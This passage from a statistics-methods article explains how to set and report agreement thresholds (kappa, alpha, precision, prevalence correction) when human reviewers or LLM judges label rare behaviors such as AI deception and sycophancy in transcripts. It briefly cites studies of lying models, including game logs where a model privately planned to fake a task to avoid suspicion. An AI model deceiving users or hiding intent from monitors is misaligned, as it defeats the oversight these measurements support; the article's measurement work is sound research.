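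The difference matters greatly when the behavior is rare. Suppose the judge catches 86% of lies, as its validation figures imply, and 1% of dialogues contain one. With a false-flag rate of 4%, about 18% of its flags would be correct, and with a rate of 0.7%, at least 55% would be. In the validation sample, 91% were correct. The 15% limit on rejected "lie" labels applies to the share of flags that are wrong, so a judge that meets it on the validation set can far exceed it where lies are rarer. The researchers' rule that every "lie" label must include a quotation found in the transcript probably reduces false flags, and having people read the 20 flagged control dialogues would show how many remain.

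Reviewers of live traffic would also have less information. Islam and colleagues' reviewers saw the correct answer, the wrong answer that the user had asserted, and the model's reasoning before anyone pressured it. KnownLieBench's human reviewers received the relevant policy facts along with each dialogue. The Among Us game logs identified the imposters and included private notes in which a model stated its intentions, such as faking a task to avoid suspicion. Ordinary transcripts rarely contain any of this, and reviewers who have to guess whether a false statement was a lie will probably agree less with each other.

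Jain and colleagues' judge decides only whether a response suggests that the user did something wrong. This identifies sycophancy in their study because all ten scenarios came from Reddit posts in which the community had already blamed the person asking. On ordinary traffic, the same test would label a pasta recipe sycophantic, since a recipe does not suggest any wrongdoing. To use the test there, someone would first have to pick out the conversations in which the user is at fault, and the kappa of 0.63 does not measure agreement on that judgment.

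## How much agreement each use of the labels needs

When a study reports a kappa of 0.63 or 0.87, readers still have to decide whether the labels are good enough, and most look up a cutoff. KnownLieBench required a kappa of at least 0.70, and many papers quote Landis and Koch's verbal scale or Krippendorff's minimums of 0.667 and 0.80. Landis, Koch and Krippendorff gave few reasons for their numbers and attached several conditions that later papers rarely repeat.

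### Landis and Koch's scale

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, presented statistical tests for studies in which several observers classify the same subjects. They named ranges of kappa to keep their wording consistent.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
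| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

They called the boundaries "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. The two agreed on 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Each neurologist put at least 7% of each city's patients in every class, so the example contains no rare label.

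Later writers did not limit the Landis and Koch scale to one example. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, note that the boundaries are arbitrary but write that Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a guideline for practitioners. In a handbook chapter on benchmarks, AgreeStat lists the scale among those practitioners use most, but expects standards to differ between fields.

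For a rare label, whether agreement is called "substantial" or "slight" depends largely on prevalence. The illustrative reviewers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, have "substantial" agreement at a prevalence of 10%, "fair" agreement at 1% and "slight" agreement at 0.1%. The scale wasn't designed for AC1, but a researcher who applied it to AC1 instead would call all three "almost perfect".

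### Krippendorff's 0.667 and 0.80

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold to a comment in his 1980 textbook on content analysis. He wrote that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. He added that this assumes the disagreement is random noise, because errors with a pattern can make two variables look related when they are not.

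Reviewer errors weaken the correlation between labels and other variables by an amount that can be calculated. If two equally skilled reviewers err independently, kappa between them is the square of the correlation between either reviewer's labels and the truth. Suppose deception has a true correlation of 0.40 with a fact that needs no reviewer, such as whether the user set a deadline. One reviewer's labels will then have a correlation with that fact of 0.40 times the square root of kappa. The table gives illustrative values and how much larger a sample must be to detect the weaker correlation.

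| Kappa between reviewers | Observed correlation | Sample size compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | about 1.25 times |
| 0.667 | 0.33 | about 1.5 times |
| 0.22 | 0.19 | about 4.5 times |

The required sample size is roughly proportional to one divided by kappa, with no abrupt change at 0.80. A researcher with plenty of transcripts can make up for a much lower kappa.

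Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff described the 0.67 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Computational linguists adopted the two numbers after Jean Carletta summarized them in 1996, and for years tried to reach 0.80 or, failing that, 0.67. Reidsma and Carletta point out that these researchers mostly used the labels to train and test classifiers, and seldom to correlate hand-coded variables. Labeling errors affect these two uses differently.

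The cutoffs also came with a condition on sample size. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software manual that follows Krippendorff's 2019 edition, advises that each category appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Reviewers A and B each flag 2% of transcripts, so by chance they would both flag 0.04% of them. Five such agreements would take 12,500 transcripts, but the running example has 1,000.

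*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) bases the cutoff on the research problem. Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss the usual test of whether agreement is better than chance and ask whether the unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows. Their software estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a minimum the researcher chooses. In their example, five people rated how competitive a political challenger appeared in 40 newspaper articles, and alpha was 0.76. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below the minimum was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80. Both probabilities are probably too extreme, because the software resamples pairs of labels, a method that Zapf and colleagues later found to give intervals that are too narrow. Whether the same data are judged adequate therefore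 depends on the chosen minimum, which the researcher has to justify separately.

### Two pairs of reviewers with the same kappa

When a label is rare and reviewers' errors are independent, kappa is roughly sensitivity times precision, so reviewers with very different error rates can have the same kappa. The next table compares two illustrative pairs of reviewers at 1% prevalence. The false-flag rate is the share of clean transcripts that a reviewer flags, or one minus specificity.

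| | Cautious pair | Eager pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| False-flag rate | 0% | 1% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both pairs fall below a cutoff of 0.667, but each is very well suited to one use and unsuited to the other. The cautious pair's flags are always right, so they can be acted on. The eager pair misses nothing, so its flags are useful for choosing transcripts that someone else will read again.

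*Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose a cutoff for alpha based on what the measurements will be used for. Evaluators watched a video and recorded when a participant grasped and released blocks. The researchers used 300 time measurements averaged over three experts as a reference, then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of systematic and random error. For each simulated evaluator, they calculated alpha against the reference and the error in the result they cared about. This gave them the worst error to expect at any value of alpha, so they could choose a cutoff that kept the error tolerable. In a new group of trained evaluators, everyone had an alpha above 0.9, but the cutoff still excluded one whose error was relatively high.

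Beckler and colleagues also looked at seven recent clinical studies of agreement. In four of them, it was unclear where the standard for good agreement came from, and the other three each used a different guideline.

The same approach works for rare labels, starting from how much error is acceptable for each use. The calculations below use the earlier example of a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, at 1% prevalence. In a set of 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 are deceptive. The reviewer flags 800 of these and misses 200, and also flags 1,980 clean transcripts.

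### Acting on a single flag

Of the reviewer's 2,780 flags, 29% are right. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the transcript to a second reader, but it is unacceptable if a flag leads directly to a published accusation against a model or removes the transcript from a training set.

Precision depends mostly on the false-flag rate. The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 and lists, for each level of precision, the highest false-flag rate that achieves it and the kappa that two reviewers with that sensitivity and false-flag rate would have. The last column shows how many clean transcripts a reviewer would have to label without a false flag before we could be 95% confident that their false-flag rate is low enough.

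| Precision | Highest false-flag rate | Kappa | Clean transcripts needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81% | 0.39 | 370 |
| 75% | 0.27% | 0.60 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.72 | 3,300 |

Most flags will be right only if the reviewer wrongly flags fewer than about 8 clean transcripts in 1,000. A kappa of 0.39 is enough for this if errors are independent, although it counts as "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and falls below Krippendorff's cutoffs. For nine flags in ten to be right, the reviewer must wrongly flag fewer than 1 clean transcript in 1,000, and few validation samples contain enough clean transcripts to confirm that.

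Having a second reviewer read only the flagged transcripts is usually a cheaper way to reduce false flags than finding a better first reviewer. If the second reviewer is equally skilled and errs independently, 94% of the transcripts that both flag are deceptive. The second reviewer reads only 28 of every 1,000 transcripts, but the share of deceptive transcripts caught falls from 80% to 64% when both reviewers must flag them.

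### Estimating how common the behavior is

The reviewer flags 2.8% of transcripts, although only 1% contain deception. Each missed case offsets a false flag, and at a prevalence of 9.1% the two kinds of error would balance, making the flag rate equal to the prevalence. The flag rate is too high when prevalence is below 9.1% and too low when it is above.

Two reviewers of this kind would both report a rate of 2.8%, and that match might look reassuring. Their kappa of 0.22 shows that many of their flags are doubtful, but not whether the rate is too high or too low. The three rows below describe different illustrative populations and reviewers.

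| Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Flag rate | Flagged by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 0.68% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 80% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.68% | 0.22 |
| 11.4% | 24% | 0% | 2.8% | 0.68% | 0.22 |

Every row has the same four counts in its agreement table. Even if both reviewers are equally skilled and err independently, these counts are compatible with any prevalence between 0.6% and 11.4%.

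A researcher who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation that links the true rate to the flag rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%.

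The error rates have to come from a calibration set of transcripts with trusted labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the correction with a confidence interval, and proposes how to divide the calibration set between true cases and clean items to shorten that interval. When the behavior is rare, an error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate far more than an error in the estimated sensitivity. Wrongly assuming a sensitivity of 0.70 gives a corrected rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, while wrongly assuming a specificity of 0.99 gives 2.3%.

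Most calibration sets are too small to estimate the false-flag rate precisely enough to correct prevalence. If a reviewer flags 10 of 500 clean transcripts, the true false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 1.0% to 3.6%, and the corrected prevalence anywhere from 0 to about 2.3%. Estimating the false-flag rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 12,000 clean transcripts.

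The correction can also return a negative prevalence, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In the calibration set, the judge found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, for an estimated false-flag rate of 3.2%. For any flag rate below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative value, which the researchers replaced with zero. With this calibration, a flag rate of 2.8% would become an estimate of zero. But the 3.2% rests on only three wrong flags, and the true rate could be as low as 0.7%. To account for such uncertainty, the researchers redrew the calibration results along with the papers in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds.

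Missed cases cause the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that monitored customer transactions in production and caught only about a fifth of the defects. On one dataset it flagged no defects, and a flag rate of zero can't be corrected into an estimate of the true rate. Where it did flag defects, a flag rate of 10% implied a true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration, partly because it counted kinds of defects to measure the judge's sensitivity but turns of conversation to measure the flag rate. It concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge is weak evidence of how common defects are.

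Another method, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the rate of the behavior in the human labels for the calibration set, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates on all the transcripts and on the calibration set. The calibration transcripts have to come from the same kind of traffic as the rest. For a rare behavior, that again means labeling many clean transcripts, because the human rate in a random sample of 300 is based on only about three cases.

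### Comparing two models

When two models deceive in 1% and 2% of their transcripts, the reviewer flags 2.8% and 3.6%, as calculated earlier. The gap between the models shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.78, and false flags add noise to both rates.

The following calculation gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

1. The two standard normal values for this design are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared is 7.85.
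2. With perfect labels, the variances are 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.02 × 0.98, which add up to 0.0295. Dividing 7.85 × 0.0295 by the squared gap, 0.01², gives about 2,300 transcripts per model.
3. With the reviewer's labels, the variances are 0.0278 × 0.9722 and 0.0356 × 0.9644, which add up to 0.0614. Dividing 7.85 × 0.0614 by 0.0078² gives about 7,900 transcripts per model.

The reviewer's errors therefore multiply the required sample size by 3.4. This is again one divided by kappa, because two such reviewers would have a kappa of 0.29 on the two models' transcripts combined. For this purpose, kappa determines how much larger the sample must be, so it needs no cutoff. A value of 0.29 is acceptable if the team can review 3.4 times as many transcripts, which it often can when the reviewer is an LLM judge.

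This holds only if the reviewer makes errors at the same rates on both models. Suppose both models deceive in 1% of transcripts, but the second writes more evasively, so the reviewer wrongly flags 2.8% of its clean transcripts, compared with 2% of the first model's. The reviewer then flags 2.8% of the first model's transcripts and 3.6% of the second's, the same as if the second model deceived twice as often and the reviewer's error rates were equal. More transcripts would make this false difference look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the same condition for reusing one calibration set across several models. The condition can easily fail, since the judges of the Among Us games agreed less with people on one model's games than on another's. Safe comparisons need a calibration sample from each model.

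Calibrating a scorer separately in each condition adds uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared how often a labeled outcome occurred in experimental conditions with 300 items each. For one pair of conditions, the researchers corrected an automatic scorer's rate separately in each condition, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero. They also examined how many of an LLM judge's labels would have to change to remove each difference.

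| Difference between conditions | Label changes that would remove it | Range if each rate is off by up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 7 | −7.7 to +12.3 |
| 7.0 points | 21 | −3.0 to +17.0 |
| −16.7 points | 50 | −26.7 to −6.7 |

Only the largest difference keeps its sign in the last column. For a rare behavior, an error of five percentage points would be larger than most of the rates being compared, so the tolerated error has to be a small fraction of a point.

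### Validating an automated classifier

Researchers often use reviewers' labels to score an automated classifier, and disagreement among the reviewers limits the score it can get. If a classifier is right about all 100,000 transcripts and a researcher scores it against one reviewer, who flagged 800 of the 1,000 transcripts that the classifier flags, its measured precision is 80%. The reviewer flagged 2,780 transcripts in total, and the classifier flags only 800 of them, so its measured recall is 29%. F1 is 0.42 and kappa is 0.41, so even a perfect classifier would fall well short of a 0.70 rule.

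A second reviewer with the same skill and independent errors would have an F1 of 0.24 against the first, and a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 0.42. A classifier with an F1 of 0.35 therefore scores higher than a second reviewer would and close to a perfect classifier, although the maximum F1 is 1. A score well above 0.42 is suspicious, because a classifier can reach it only by making some of the reviewer's mistakes. A classifier that copied the reviewer exactly would score 1.0, even though 71% of its flags would be wrong.

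Training a classifier on the reviewer's labels can teach it those mistakes. Reidsma and Carletta simulated this with 3,000 items that had known correct labels in five categories. They added errors to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the imperfect labels, and tested it on the other 1,000 items, first against the imperfect labels and then against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1, and for two kinds of error.

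When the coders' errors were random, they mostly did not affect what the network learned. The network was more accurate than its test score suggested, because some of its correct answers were marked wrong when they contradicted wrong labels. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score was too high because the test labels had the same bias. This could happen even when kappa was above 0.8 if the network's input was only weakly related to the correct label. The five categories were of similar size, so these kappa values do not carry over to rare labels, but a classifier can still learn reviewers' systematic errors on rare labels. For example, if reviewers regularly mistake fiction for deception, a classifier trained and tested on their labels will flag fiction as deception and earn a high score for it.

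Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking whether the two coders' labels are still related on the items where they disagree. That check cannot work for a yes-or-no label, because on those items one reviewer always says "yes" and the other "no". Researchers can instead read the disputed transcripts and note whether one reviewer flagged most of them and whether they are mostly of one kind.

### What a majority of three can do

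A consensus label raises the limit on a classifier's score if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose three reviewers with the same skill label every transcript and the majority decides. At least two of them correctly flag a deceptive transcript with a probability of 3 × 0.80² × 0.20 + 0.80³ = 0.896, and wrongly flag a clean one with a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012.

| | One reviewer | Majority of three |
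|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 0.12% |
| Precision | 29% | 88% |
| Reported prevalence (truth: 1%) | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| F1 of a perfect classifier | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Kappa with an equally good reviewer or panel | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The three reviewers' kappa with one another is still 0.22, so a study that reports only that figure would make its majority labels look much worse than they are. Kappa between the majority labels of two separate panels describes those labels better, but measuring it takes six reviewers.

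The third reviewer has to read only the roughly 4% of transcripts on which the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot change the outcome elsewhere. The panel therefore requires little more than two readings per transcript. To compare the models that deceive in 1% and 2% of transcripts, a team would need about 2,800 transcripts and 5,800 labels per model, instead of 7,900 labels per model from a single reviewer.

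Shared errors undo most of the gain. In the next table, each reviewer still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-flag rate of 2%, and reviewers miss cases independently. The columns differ in how many of each reviewer's false flags fall on transcripts that mislead every reviewer. In the middle column, no two reviewers share any of the remaining false flags. The two panels are made up of different people or models, but the same transcripts mislead both.

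| | Independent false flags | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of one reviewer | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Kappa between two reviewers | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Precision of the majority | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Kappa between two panels | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

From left to right, every kappa rises and the majority becomes less accurate, so a team that chose its panel by kappa would pick the least accurate one. A panel of three LLM judges built on similar models, or of three people trained by the same person, may well belong in the middle or right-hand column.

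Krippendorff warns that agreement is also deceptively high when reviewers resolve uncertainties by consensus or receive thorough but undocumented training. Discussion may still improve the final labels, so researchers should save each reviewer's own label before the discussion starts.

Agreement figures alone can't show which column a panel belongs in. That requires checking a sample of the majority's flags against information the panel didn't have, such as the correct answer, the applicable policy or a record of what the model did. Among 50 flags, about 6 would be wrong if errors were independent and about 26 if half of the false flags were shared, so a sample of that size is enough to tell these two cases apart.

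### What a report should state

The following table lists the information readers need to redo these calculations for other uses of the labels, with values for reviewers A and B.

| Item | Reviewers A and B |
|---|---|
| The four counts | Both flag 10, only A 10, only B 10, neither 970 |
| Positive agreement with a 95% interval | 0.50 (0.28 to 0.67) |
| Negative agreement with a 95% interval | 0.99 (0.985 to 0.994) |
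| Kappa or alpha with a 95% interval | Kappa 0.49 (0.30 to 0.68) |
| Sampling design | 1,000 transcripts, drawn at random from the traffic in question |

The four counts matter most, because every coefficient in the table can be calculated from them. If the sample is enriched, a study needs to report separate counts for each part of it, along with the share of that part's traffic that the reviewers labeled. With more than two reviewers, a study can report how many transcripts received each combination of labels. If the rubric covers several behaviors, each one needs its own row of counts.

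A study should also describe how fully it met Krippendorff's conditions for choosing reviewers, instructing them and having them work independently. For an LLM judge, the equivalent details are the model's name and version, the full prompt, and how the software handled output it could not read.

If the researchers later settled the 20 disputed transcripts, they should publish how many of the flags raised by only one reviewer were right, because very different error rates could produce the same four counts.
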